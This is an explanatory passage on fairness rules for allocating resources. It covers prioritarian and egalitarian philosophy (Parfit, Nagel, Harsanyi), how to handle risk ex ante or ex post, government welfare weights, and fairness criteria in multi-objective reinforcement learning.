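The worst-case loss grows with the number of stakeholders, but the typical loss can shrink. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) model each item's benefit to each person as an independent random draw from a single distribution. They prove that max-min's price of fairness tends to zero as the numbers of people and items grow together, as long as extremely large benefits are rare enough.

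Suppose 1,000 people share 1,000 items, and each person's benefit from each item is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. According to a formula for this random case, max-min can give the worst-off person about 0.993. The total is then at least about 993 out of a possible 1,000, a loss of under 1%, while the worst-case theorem for divisible resources allows a loss of up to 99.6%. The loss is small because each person values many items at close to 1, and with so many possible pairings, there is almost always a way to give everyone one of those items.

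The result depends on each person's benefits being independent across items, so that someone who gets little from one item is as likely as anyone else to get a lot from the next. The clinic's slow patients, by contrast, consistently need more time. Before applying either result, a designer should check whether the same people repeatedly need more of the resource to get the same benefit. If they do, the worst-case figures are the better guide.

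### A loss by whose measure?

The price of fairness measures loss in the plain sum of benefits, so it is always zero for the linear rule, which maximizes that sum. A defender of a concave rule can fairly object that this assumes the plain sum is the right measure of value. If benefits to the worse off matter more, the linear outcome wastes value.

In the first clinic, the loss depends on how benefit is measured. Switching from the linear outcome to the square-root outcome reduces total benefit by 27%. Switching back reduces the square root's equally distributed equivalent by 40%, from 0.185 to 0.111. Under the logarithmic rule, the linear outcome's equivalent is zero because six patients get no care.

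*Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) repeats the analysis for indivisible items, but measures the loss in the worst-off person's benefit. The linear rule can leave someone with nothing when another division would have given everyone something. With three or more people, the logarithmic rule can leave the worst-off person with an arbitrarily small fraction of what the worst-off person would get under max-min. With two people, that fraction is always at least half.

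Bertsimas and colleagues give two reasons for using the sum. Managers already use it, and when money can change hands, a larger total lets the winners compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The second reason is weak here because the paper is about problems where such payments are not possible, so an airline that saves no time gets no compensation from those that do.

The figure is still useful to someone who rejects the sum as a measure of value, as long as the benefits are in units that people can add up and understand. On the 2005 day, the logarithmic rule saved 277.5 fewer minutes in total than the linear rule, but the airline that saved nothing under the linear rule saved 892.5 minutes. A regulator can show the airlines both numbers without first persuading them to accept a particular alpha.

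## Why give more weight to people who have less, and how much more?

Prioritarians accept a smaller total when enough of the benefit goes to people who are worse off. Parfit brought the view to prominence in a 1991 lecture, which opens with a family deciding where to live.

### Nagel's two children

In a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The parent must choose between a city, where the second child could get special treatment, and a suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel thought helping the second child was still more urgent, though other considerations might outweigh this. In Parfit's numerical version, the city gives the first child 20 and the second 10, while the suburb gives them 25 and 9.

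The linear rule picks the suburb, by 34 to 30. The table gives each option's equally distributed equivalent.

| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15.00 | 17.00 | Suburb |
| Square root | 14.57 | 16.00 | Suburb |
| Logarithm | 14.14 | 15.00 | Suburb |
| Alpha = 2 | 13.33 | 13.24 | City |
| Max-min | 10.00 | 9.00 | City |

The suburb also scores higher under the square root and the logarithm. The logarithm compares proportional gains, and the first child's 25% is more than the second child's 11%. The city scores higher only when alpha is above about 1.9. If the gains stayed at 5 and 1, the second child would have to start below 4, instead of at 9, for the city to score higher under the logarithm, and below about 0.5 under the square root.

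So the case that philosophers often use to motivate priority needs a steeper curve than the square root or the logarithm, the two most familiar ones. That result shouldn't carry too much weight, because Parfit warned that his figures look more precise than he meant them to be. Nagel also made a weaker claim, that an improvement for the second child matters more than an "equal or somewhat greater" one for the first. Under the square root, this holds as long as the first child's gain is below about 1.5 units, and under the logarithm, up to about 2.2. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim could therefore use either rule, but neither fits the view that the city is still the right choice when the healthy child stands to gain five times as much.

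### Priority without equality

Parfit defines the Priority View as the view that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He argues that this is different from a belief in equality, though the two can sound alike. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at level 9 matters just as much whether everyone else is at 9 or at 900.

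Parfit uses "egalitarian" for someone who thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. He raises what he calls the levelling-down objection to this view. Suppose a disaster blinds everyone who can see and does nothing for those already blind. Inequality has fallen, so an egalitarian has to say that the disaster made things better in one respect, although it was worse for some people and better for nobody. Most egalitarians also care about the total and would call the disaster bad overall. In a later defence of his own view, Parfit (2012) replied that this overall verdict does not answer the objection, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. A concave sum avoids the objection because its score falls whenever someone loses and nobody gains.

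Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends egalitarianism, thinks the objection rests on the false principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. In his counterexample, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman could conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better. But having the first child isn't worse for that child, who would otherwise not exist, or for the second child, who never exists. Prioritarians can answer without using the principle by asking whether four people at 1, 1, 5 and 5 are in any way better placed than the same people at 3, 7, 10 and 15. The gaps are smaller in the first outcome, but its two worst-off people have much less.

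In another of Parfit's cases, two halves of the world's population don't know about each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 145. Inequality can't cause envy or domination here, yet some people still prefer 145 for all. They might think inequality is bad in itself, or they might give priority to the half at 100. Ranking the equal world higher requires much less steepness here than in Nagel's case. Under the square root, the unequal world is equivalent to everyone being at 145.7, just above the equal world's 145. Under the logarithm, it is equivalent to 141.4, so the equal world ranks higher. The ranking switches at an alpha of about 0.58.

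Egalitarianism and prioritarianism can share one formula. According to a theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concave sum always ranks outcomes the same way as the total minus some measure of inequality. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, argues more generally that both views can use the same measures of social welfare, and that they differ over why an outcome is better. Choosing a square-root rule therefore doesn't commit a designer to either view.

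Prioritarians also have to decide whether to compare how well off people are at a given time or over their whole lives. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The rich patients are worse off during the illness but better off over their whole lives. He sets the problem aside by assuming that the same people are worse off on both measures. That may not be true in an actual system, and the same curve would then give priority to different people depending on whether it was applied to their wellbeing over a week or over a lifetime.

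### The axioms that single out a concave sum

The Pigou-Dalton principle, separability and continuity together distinguish concave sums from their rivals. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after small enough changes to anyone's level.

The table, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes leximin and a sufficientist rule. Leximin refines max-min by comparing the second worst off when the worst off are tied, and so on. The sufficientist rule gives absolute priority to people below some threshold.

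| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concave sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sufficientist | Only below the threshold | Yes | No |

Only the concave sum meets all three. This is a theorem about every rule that depends only on levels of well-being, not on who has which level, and that counts it as better when someone gains and nobody loses. The theorem allows the square root, the logarithm and any other strictly concave function that always rises.

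Without separability, even people who died long ago can affect a choice. For example, we can add to Nagel's case a third person, who lived in ancient Egypt, and apply a generalized Gini rule with weights of 12, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off. If the Egyptian's life was at level 5, the suburb wins by 103 to 100. If it was at level 30, the city wins by 190 to 188. The result changes because the second child's benefit counts 2 times as much as the first child's when the Egyptian is the worst off of the three, and 6 times as much when the Egyptian is the best off.

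Temkin accepts this kind of dependence. In his example, space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants are either much better off or much worse off than everyone else in the universe. The inhabitants' absolute level of well-being and their gain are the same in both cases. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else. A prioritarian can reply that the gain is worth the same in both cases, but that when the inhabitants are better off, we also regret being unable to send the asteroid to people who need it more. This reply explains the different reactions, but it will not satisfy someone who feels that relative position matters in itself.

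Without continuity, a tiny change in one person's level can reverse a ranking even when another person has far more at stake. Leximin, which lacks continuity, ranks (5, 100) above (5, 6) because the worst off are tied and the other person does better. If the first person's level in (5, 100) falls from 5 to 4.999, leximin ranks (5, 6) higher, although choosing it gives the first person only 0.001 more and the second person 94 less.

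### Can anyone argue for priority?

Many prioritarians simply find it plausible that equal benefits can differ in moral weight. The legal scholar Matthew Adler offers an argument for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. On his view, each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, the better-off person has a claim to keep a certain amount of well-being, and the worse-off person has a claim to receive the same amount. Because the amounts are equal, they can't make one claim stronger than the other. If people's levels of well-being affect the strength of their claims at all, the worse-off person's claim is stronger, so the transfer is an improvement. The framework also supports separability, because it is hard to see why a stranger's level should strengthen or weaken your claim once any effect on your own well-being is included.

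A utilitarian will reject that condition and can start from a rival axiom: when two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, the outcome that gives one of them the larger gain is better. Together with the background conditions, this axiom leads to the linear rule, just as the other three lead to a concave sum. It also implies that Nagel's family should move to the suburb. Adler's argument shows that priority follows from modest assumptions, but it won't persuade someone who rejects them.

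Nils Holtug, another defender of priority, assigns moral value to the combination of a gain and the recipient's level of well-being, which is close to restating the priority view. Lara Buchak asks what a cautious person would choose if they didn't know whose place they would occupy, and her answer supports the generalized Gini rule rather than a concave sum. Utilitarians also argue from risk, for example with a theorem by John Harsanyi.

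### Is a concave sum just a linear sum with new labels?

Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a separate view at all. If we define a new measure of well-being as the square root of the old one, the sum of square roots becomes a plain sum of the new measure and ranks every outcome exactly as before. So the supposed prioritarian could be a utilitarian who measures well-being on a different scale.

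The usual reply is that the difference between the two scales is substantive. Going from 0 to 1 benefits a person as much as going from 99 to 100 on the old scale, but about 20 times as much on the new one. At most one scale can be right, and we should settle which by thinking about what makes a life go well, before asking how to add lives up. Choosing the new scale because it turns the preferred ranking into a plain sum would reverse that order. Once we have an independent measure of benefit, the linear and concave rules rank some outcomes differently.

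McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, is not satisfied with this reply. If every prioritarian ranking is also the utilitarian ranking on some other account of welfare, the prioritarian version adds a step without producing any new rankings, which McCarthy calls "gratuitous complexity". He also doubts that we have the independent measure the reply needs. People can judge directly that they prefer one dollar to nothing more strongly than eleven dollars to ten, or we can infer the size of a benefit from their choices between gambles. The two methods may disagree, so a ranking that is linear by one may be concave by the other. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, finds the same split among prioritarians. Some treat the amount of well-being as a basic notion, while others define it through gambles, and she concludes that they hold entirely distinct theories.

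The objection is strongest where the numbers have no meaning beyond the ranking they produce, and weaker where people can discuss the size of a benefit directly. For example, anyone who takes the square root of years of healthy life should be able to say whether a fiftieth year does a person as much good as a fifth. If it does, the square root expresses moral priority for people with fewer healthy years. If it does less good, part of the curve reflects that smaller benefit, and only the rest expresses priority.

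### Many small gains against one large loss

Some people turn to concave rules because they object to sacrificing one person for the minor convenience of many. These rules still allow that sacrifice if enough people gain, but they require more gainers than a simple sum does. Suppose a policy would lower one person from 9 to 1 and raise others from 100 to 101. The table shows how many people have to gain for the policy to raise the score.

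| Rule | Gainers needed |
|---|---|
| Linear | 9 |
| Square root | 41 |
| Logarithm | 221 |
| Alpha = 2 | 8,978 |
| Max-min | No number is enough |

Each gainer adds a fixed positive amount, so at any finite alpha enough gainers will outweigh the loss. Even 8,978 gainers would be a small fraction of the users of a service with a million. The only exception in the alpha family is when someone falls to zero under the logarithm or a higher alpha, because no number of gainers can then outweigh the loss. Under the square root, 61 gainers would be enough to outweigh a fall to zero.

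Leximin blocks the trade at every level, but it also blocks reasonable trades. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and a group of other people all have the same serious chronic illness. Darsh also gets occasional headaches, so he is slightly worse off. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, no matter how many others it could cure.

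Sufficientists give absolute priority only to people below a threshold of well-being. If the threshold is 50, no number of people rising from 100 to 101 could make up for one person's fall from 9 to 1. The same is true of a fall from 9 to 8.99, even though a single person's rise from 100 to 101 would outweigh it under both the square root and the logarithm.

Above the threshold, the sufficientist rule in the table is linear. Roger Crisp, who defends a view of this kind, sets the threshold at the point where compassion ends. He argues that we feel compassion for the poor when we compare them with the rich, but not for the rich when we compare them with the super-rich. Prioritarians reply with a case in which well-being is proportional to length of life, and a drug could let half the population live 300 years and the other half 100, or let everyone live 200. If 100 years reaches the threshold,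 the sufficientist is indifferent. Most people would probably prefer 200 years for everyone, which suggests that priority for the worse off doesn't stop at any particular level. Under the square-root rule, about 187 years for everyone would be as good as the unequal outcome, and under the logarithmic rule, about 173 would be.

All these comparisons involve a fixed set of people. When the number of people can change, a concave sum can rank a large population with very little each above a smaller, better-off one. Ten people at level 100 have a total well-being of 1,000, so under the linear rule a population at level 1 ranks higher only if it has more than 1,000 members. Under the square-root rule, 101 members are enough, even though their total well-being is about a tenth as large. Averaging the transformed levels instead of adding them removes this result and doesn't change any rankings for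 a fixed population.

### Estimates of steepness

None of these arguments gives a value for alpha. Parfit says we must use our judgement to decide how large a benefit to the better off would outweigh a smaller one to the worse off. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, treat the freedom to choose alpha as an advantage, because the curve can give the worse off any degree of priority from almost none to almost absolute. They acknowledge that prioritarianism has so far had little influence on how governments work.

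Governments use numbers that look like alpha. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption at 1.0. At that value, doubling a person's consumption halves the good that an extra pound does them, as it would if well-being rose with the logarithm of consumption. The Treasury uses this number to help decide how much less a pound is worth to future people, who will probably be richer. The guidance also cites higher estimates of 1.3, from a 2008 study by Layard and colleagues that used surveys of how happy people say they are, and 1.5, from a 2018 study by Groom and Maddison that pooled several methods. On 30 June 2026, HM Treasury published the conclusions of an independent review of its approach to discounting, so it is worth checking the 1.0 against them before using it.

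Analysts can also use an elasticity of this kind to weight costs and benefits by the incomes of the people they fall on. The standard method calculates a household's weight by dividing a reference income by the household's own income, then raising the result to the power of the elasticity. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends this method to US agencies. The table shows the weights that the three British figures would imply.

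| Elasticity | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

These figures all describe how money affects well-being, and they don't measure moral priority. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth explains that the weights are meant to make a recorded dollar represent the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. A linear rule then adds up the results.

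In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, added optional income weights to its instructions for cost-benefit analysis. According to *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, the weights assume that everyone has the same utility function, that extra income adds less utility the more a person has, and that society's welfare is the plain sum of these utilities. The Trump administration withdrew the instructions in January 2025, as Robinson records in the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Britain is moving the other way, with a new Green Book, the government's manual for appraising projects, that encourages analysts more firmly to use distributional weights where they are relevant. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the change.

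A survey that asks people how to divide money would not isolate moral priority either, because a preference for helping the poor could reflect either kind of flattening. The survey has to state each benefit in units of well-being, as Parfit's cases do. Someone who prefers 145 for everyone in the divided world, but would move Nagel's family to the suburb, has an alpha between about 0.58 and 1.9. This wide range assumes that the person understands the units and answers consistently.

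Moral priority for people who are worse off adds to the extra weight that estimates of the value of money already give them. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income and is zero at £1,000 a year. An extra pound then does 4 times as much good for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £40,000, so a linear rule gives it 4 times the weight. Taking the square root of well-being raises the ratio to 5.1, and taking the logarithm raises it to 6.4. The Treasury's figure of 1.0 justifies the ratio of 4, but any higher ratio needs a moral argument.

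## Should the rule apply to chances, to final outcomes or to each step?

A designer who has chosen a curve still has to decide what to apply it to, because a system rarely knows how its actions will turn out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin flip decides which of two people, Carlie or Dave, ends up at a benefit level of 80 and which at 20. Each has an expected level of 50. Suppose the system could instead guarantee them both the same level. How high would that level have to be for the system to prefer it to the coin flip?

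If the system averages first, each person's expected level is 50, so it prefers the sure option only above 50, whatever the curve. If it applies the square root first, either result of the flip scores √80 + √20, or about 13.4. Two people at 45 get the same score, so the system prefers any sure level above 45. The threshold is 40 under the logarithm and 32 at alpha = 2. A linear rule gives a threshold of 50 in either order. By Jensen's inequality, applying a strictly concave function before averaging always gives a lower score than applying it afterward if anyone's level is uncertain.

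### Three prioritarian rules for risk

Ex ante prioritarianism applies the curve to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. Ex post prioritarianism applies the curve to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results for each outcome, and averages these totals by probability. A third rule finds each outcome's equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and averages those levels by probability.

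The table applies the square root to three situations. Each figure is the sure level for both people that would be exactly as good.

| Situation | Ex ante | Ex post | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides who gets 80 and who gets 20 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| A coin puts both at 80 or both at 20 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Carlie gets 80 and Dave 20 for certain | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The ex ante rule does not penalize inequality that results from a fair coin toss. The ex post rule scores all three situations the same, so a fair chance does not improve the score, and a risk that both people share is penalized as heavily as a gap between them. The expected-equivalent rule penalizes only gaps between people in the final outcome.

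Under that third rule, though, people whom a choice can't affect may change the ranking. Suppose Carlie could get either a coin flip between 80 and 20 or a sure 49. If she is the only person in the calculation, the flip ranks higher, by 50 to 49. If we include Dave, who will be at 50 whatever happens, the sure option ranks higher, by 49.5 to 48.7. The ex ante and ex post rules avoid this problem.

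Some prioritarians also worry that the ex post rule gives no weight to fair chances. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines that Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless treated, and that doctors can save only one, who will then live to 80. Saving Jack without a coin toss gives the same ex post score as tossing a coin to decide whom to save. Parfit thinks the doctors should toss the coin, which would give Jack and Jill each a life expectancy of 60. He therefore proposes a hybrid that gives priority both to people with worse prospects and to people who end up worse off.

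### A choice between two principles

Two plausible principles conflict in the coin-flip example. Under state dominance, one option is better than another if its outcome is better no matter how the uncertainty resolves. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, one option is better than another if it raises at least one person's expected well-being and lowers nobody's. Two options are equally good under this principle if each person's expected well-being is the same in both.

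Suppose the sure option gives Carlie and Dave 46 each. Under the square root, this is better than 80 for one and 20 for the other whichever way the coin lands, so state dominance favours the sure option. But both people expect 4 units more from the flip, so the Pareto principle favours the flip. The same conflict arises under any strictly concave rule, because some equal level below 50 is better than (80, 20). The ex ante rule violates state dominance, and the other two rules violate the Pareto principle. Generalized Gini rules and leximin must also violate one of the two, since the conflict arises for any ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle.

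Parfit gives up the Pareto principle. He imagines two strangers, one at 10 and the other at 80, and we don't know which is which. We can raise either the worse-off one to 20 or the better-off one to 91. Raising the better-off one gives each stranger a higher expectation, 50.5 rather than 50, but Parfit would still help the worse-off one. He points out that we know someone is at 10, and that this person would do worse under the option that looks better for everyone. His argument is persuasive when the uncertainty is only about who will lose, but it is harder to accept when everyone faces the same risk together, where Parfit also applies it.

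### Harsanyi's theorem

The linear rule satisfies both principles. It ranks 46 each below (80, 20), so it prefers the coin flip on either test. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) based a general argument for adding up utilities on this kind of agreement. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took adding for granted, and that Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

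The theorem uses expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If a ranking of gambles obeys the theory's axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that better gambles always have higher average utility. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's three conditions:

- The overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse, obeys the axioms.
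- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person also obeys the axioms.
- The overall ranking satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle.

If all three hold, the overall ranking follows the expected sum of individual utilities, once we choose a suitable scale for each person.

A coin flip between two outcomes shows why the sum has to be linear. Expected utility theory requires the flip's score to be the average of the two outcomes' scores. The Pareto principle requires the flip to be as good as an outcome that gives everyone, for certain, the average of their two utilities. If such an outcome exists, its score must therefore be halfway between the other two. A sum of utilities, weighted or not, meets this requirement, but a strictly concave sum scores that outcome too high.

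The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the argument to AI design. It concludes that designers should probably not add a term for equality to an AI's utility function, because the theorem's axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind such a term.

The theorem is less secure when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) stress that it does not extend well to the framework most economists prefer, in which each person has their own probabilities. Suppose Carlie and Dave each feel 90% sure of getting 80 while the other gets 20. Each expects 74, so both would turn down a sure 70. But one of them will get 20, and their combined total will be 100 instead of 140. Others have little reason to defer to their agreement, because it rests on beliefs that can't both be right.

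### What is a gamble worth to the person who takes it?

Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities that represent how good gambles are for people. To turn it into an argument for adding up well-being, we need the Bernoulli assumption, which says that a gamble is exactly as good for someone as its expected well-being. An even chance of a well-being of 80 or 20 would then be as good for Carlie as a sure 50.

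That could be false, because losing 30 units of well-being might matter more to her than gaining 30. Suppose she and Dave each value a gamble by its expected square root of well-being. The coin flip is then worth the same to each of them as a sure 45, so a sure 46 is better for both. In this case the ex post square-root rule satisfies both state dominance and the Pareto principle. The linear rule violates the Pareto principle because it still ranks the flip above the sure 46.

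This works only if the two curves match exactly. If people value gambles by their expected logarithm, the flip is worth a sure 40 to each, so a sure 42 is better for both. An ex post square-root rule would still rank the flip higher, because 42 is below its threshold of 45.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think that utility in his sense measures well-being. Greaves defends him, arguing that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not clearly refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one based on gambles. In her view, the dispute is largely about what words mean.

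Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) answer the objection differently. They assume an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by a sum of utilities, and whose ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. They prove that the utilities in that sum must also represent people's preferences among gambles. A critic can question these assumptions, since an observer who adds up well-being will violate the Pareto principle whenever gambles are worth less to people than their expected well-being.

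Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a concave rule for well-being. But it does mean that a designer who applies such a rule ex post, and who also accepts that gambles are worth their expected well-being, has to accept choices that lower everyone's expected well-being.

### One person with two possible futures

The ex post rule can favor an option that lowers a person's expected well-being even when no one else is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would give her a well-being of 4 if she develops it and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would give her 2 or 10, respectively. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second, but the ex post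 square-root rule ranks the first higher because the expected square root of her well-being is 2.32, compared with 2.29 for the second.

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) first raised this kind of case as an objection to prioritarianism. If Anandi is the only person affected, her possible loss comes with a possible gain to herself. The situation seems different if Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment, Chimwala will certainly have the slight one, and doctors can treat only one of them, because Chimwala's larger gain does not compensate Bernard. With the same numbers, however, the ex post rule gives the same result in both cases. When only one person is affected, the ex ante and expected-equivalent rules rank options by that person's expected well-being.

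Parfit replies that Anandi's case isn't so special. In the case of the two strangers, if one of them, Tom, turns out to be at 10 after we helped the other, he could complain that we should have helped whoever was worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would accept his complaint. If Tom had been the only person affected, he would have faced the same odds and could make the same complaint. Parfit also thinks we should be cautious when we choose for someone else without knowing what they want.

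Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, doubts that caution supports giving priority to the worse off. He imagines finding an unconscious stranger who is equally likely to wake up healthy or severely disabled. A treatment would ease the disability, but it would cause a slight stroke if the stranger was going to be healthy, and the harm from the stroke would be slightly larger than the benefit of easing the disability. A cautious person might well leave the stranger alone, but treatment is the better choice under the prioritarian rule.

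Otsuka's main argument is that we measure well-being by the choices a fully rational, self-interested person would make between gambles. Anandi would then rationally want her expected well-being maximized, and it is hard to see how doing so could be wrong. This argument gives a reason for the Bernoulli assumption. Someone who rejects the assumption can say that the treatment for the severe impairment is better for her. Other prioritarians keep the assumption but apply the curve only when people's interests conflict. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that the objection rests on an intuition that isn't decisive.

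### Ex ante priority over a sequence of choices

An ex ante rule never lowers everyone's expectations in a single choice, but it can do so over a sequence. Suppose a system acts after a coin toss. It can give Carlie and Dave 48 each, or it can give 80 to one and 20 to the other, with the 80 going to Carlie after heads and to Dave after tails. Nothing is uncertain by the time it chooses, so under an ex ante square-root rule it gives them 48 each whichever way the coin lands. If it had always chosen the unequal option, each person would have expected 50 before the toss.

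The ex ante rule itself would have ranked the unequal plan higher before the toss. A system that recalculates as information arrives therefore abandons its original plan, which lowers everyone's expected benefit before the toss.

The designer could make the system stick to its original plan. After heads, the system would then have to leave Dave at 20 when he could have had 48, because of a chance he has already lost. That is hard to reconcile with giving priority to the worse off. The designer would also have to decide when the plan begins. Expectations could count from the coin toss, the system's launch or some earlier date, and each starting point can produce a different choice. So the ex ante rule's respect for expectations is a weaker advantage over the ex post rule than it first appears.

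### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning also have to decide when to apply the curve. Their agents learn a policy (a way of choosing actions) from several rewards, which can include one for each user. An episode is one complete run of the task, and a return is a user's total reward over that run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three criteria.

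| Criterion | Order of calculation | Counterpart in philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarized expected returns | Average each user's return over episodes, then apply the rule | Ex ante |
| Expected scalarized returns | Apply the rule to the returns in each episode, then average | Ex post or expected equivalent |
| Returns of scalarized rewards | Apply the rule to the rewards at each step, then add up the steps | None of the three |

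Fan and colleagues give an example in which the first two criteria disagree. One policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, while another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. Welfare is the geometric mean of the users' returns. The random policy wins with a score of 0.5 if the agent averages returns across episodes before computing welfare, but loses with a score of 0 if the agent computes welfare for each episode and then averages. Fan and colleagues choose to score each episode because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and evens out only on average. This choice also makes the learning problem harder.

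The second criterion has two counterparts because a geometric mean is an equally distributed equivalent, while a sum of logarithms is not. The two always rank sure outcomes the same way, but they can disagree under uncertainty. Suppose one policy gives both users 1 or both users 9, with equal chances, and another gives both users 4 for certain. The average geometric mean favors the risky policy, 5 to 4, while the average sum of logarithms favors the safe one, 2.77 to 2.20. A designer who switches to logarithms for convenience may therefore change which policy the agent chooses.

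*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) suggests averaging the results before scoring them when people benefit from many runs of a policy, and scoring each run when they benefit from only one. For example, daily variation in a power plant's emissions matters if regulators fine the plant for every day above a limit, but not if they only limit its emissions over a whole year. Similarly, a patient who can choose a treatment only once will live with a single result.

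Fairness between users also depends on whether the same people come back. If Fan and colleagues' random policy serves the same two users a thousand times, each will get about 500 units, so averaging each user's benefits before applying the rule describes their situation well. If every episode serves two new people, half of them get nothing and nobody receives the average.

### Applying the rule at each step

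The third criterion can ignore how benefits add up over time. Suppose a system gives out one indivisible unit in each of ten rounds, to either of two users. A square root applied to each round scores every round at 1, whoever gets the unit, so giving all ten units to one user scores the same as alternating. Applied to the totals, the square root scores 3.16 for giving everything to one user and 4.47 for five units each, so it prefers alternating. (The logarithm can't be used round by round here, because someone always gets zero.)

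Scoring each round can even make both users worse off. Suppose the system can also split the unit, but splitting wastes some of it and leaves each user with 0.3. Under the square root, a split round scores 1.10, while giving the whole unit to one user scores 1. The system therefore splits every time, and each user ends up with 3 units instead of the 5 they would have had by taking turns.

Still, some benefits and harms don't simply add up over time. Someone who eats twice as much this week can't safely go without food next week. Mertens and colleagues give the example of car impacts, where many light ones don't cause the injuries that a single violent one does. For harms like these, it makes sense to apply the curve at each step.

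They argue that one decision can involve several timescales at once, and test this on an invented workplace with three workers and three tasks. A worker's daily dose of a toxic substance is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56. Each worker's score is close to 1 at low doses, falls steeply around a threshold, and flattens near 0 at high doses. The thresholds are 25 units for a day and 400 for a 30-day month.

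The researchers trained one policy for each criterion, then a fourth that combined all three by multiplying their scores.

| Score based on | What the trained policy did |
|---|---|
| Each month's dose | Rotated the workers and kept all three near 400, sometimes exceeding the daily limit |
| Average monthly dose | Protected the two more skilled workers by rotating them and let the third exceed the threshold |
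| Each day's dose | Mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills |
| All three combined | Put the least skilled worker on the most toxic task even more often |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company can't keep everyone safe on every timescale without more staff or better protection, and that an employer who checked only one timescale might not notice this. They describe the experiment, which used three training runs for each method, as a proof of concept.

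The contrast between the policies may be due as much to the training methods as to the criteria. Under the published formula, three workers at exactly 400 units score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Leaving the least skilled worker on the most toxic task all month would score nearly 2, because the other two would be well below the threshold and the least skilled worker's score can't go below zero. This holds whether the agent averages before or after applying the curve. So the even rotation doesn't seem to be the best policy under the criterion used to train it, and a different algorithm might have found the more harmful policy.

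The curve's shape also helps explain why the least skilled worker fared so badly. The curve is concave below the threshold but convex above it, so a further dose barely lowers the score of a worker who is already far over the threshold, and an optimizer gains by concentrating exposure on that person. The combined method multiplied scores across timescales but added them across workers, so two safe workers could make up for one in danger. If the penalty had kept getting steeper as doses rose, leaving the least skilled worker on the most toxic task would have scored badly on all three timescales.

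## What does the logarithmic rule guarantee when goods are divided?

When people divide goods, the logarithmic rule gives each of them stronger protection against envy than any other rule in the alpha family. It maximizes Nash welfare, a quantity that takes its name from a theory of bargaining.

### Nash's bargaining solution

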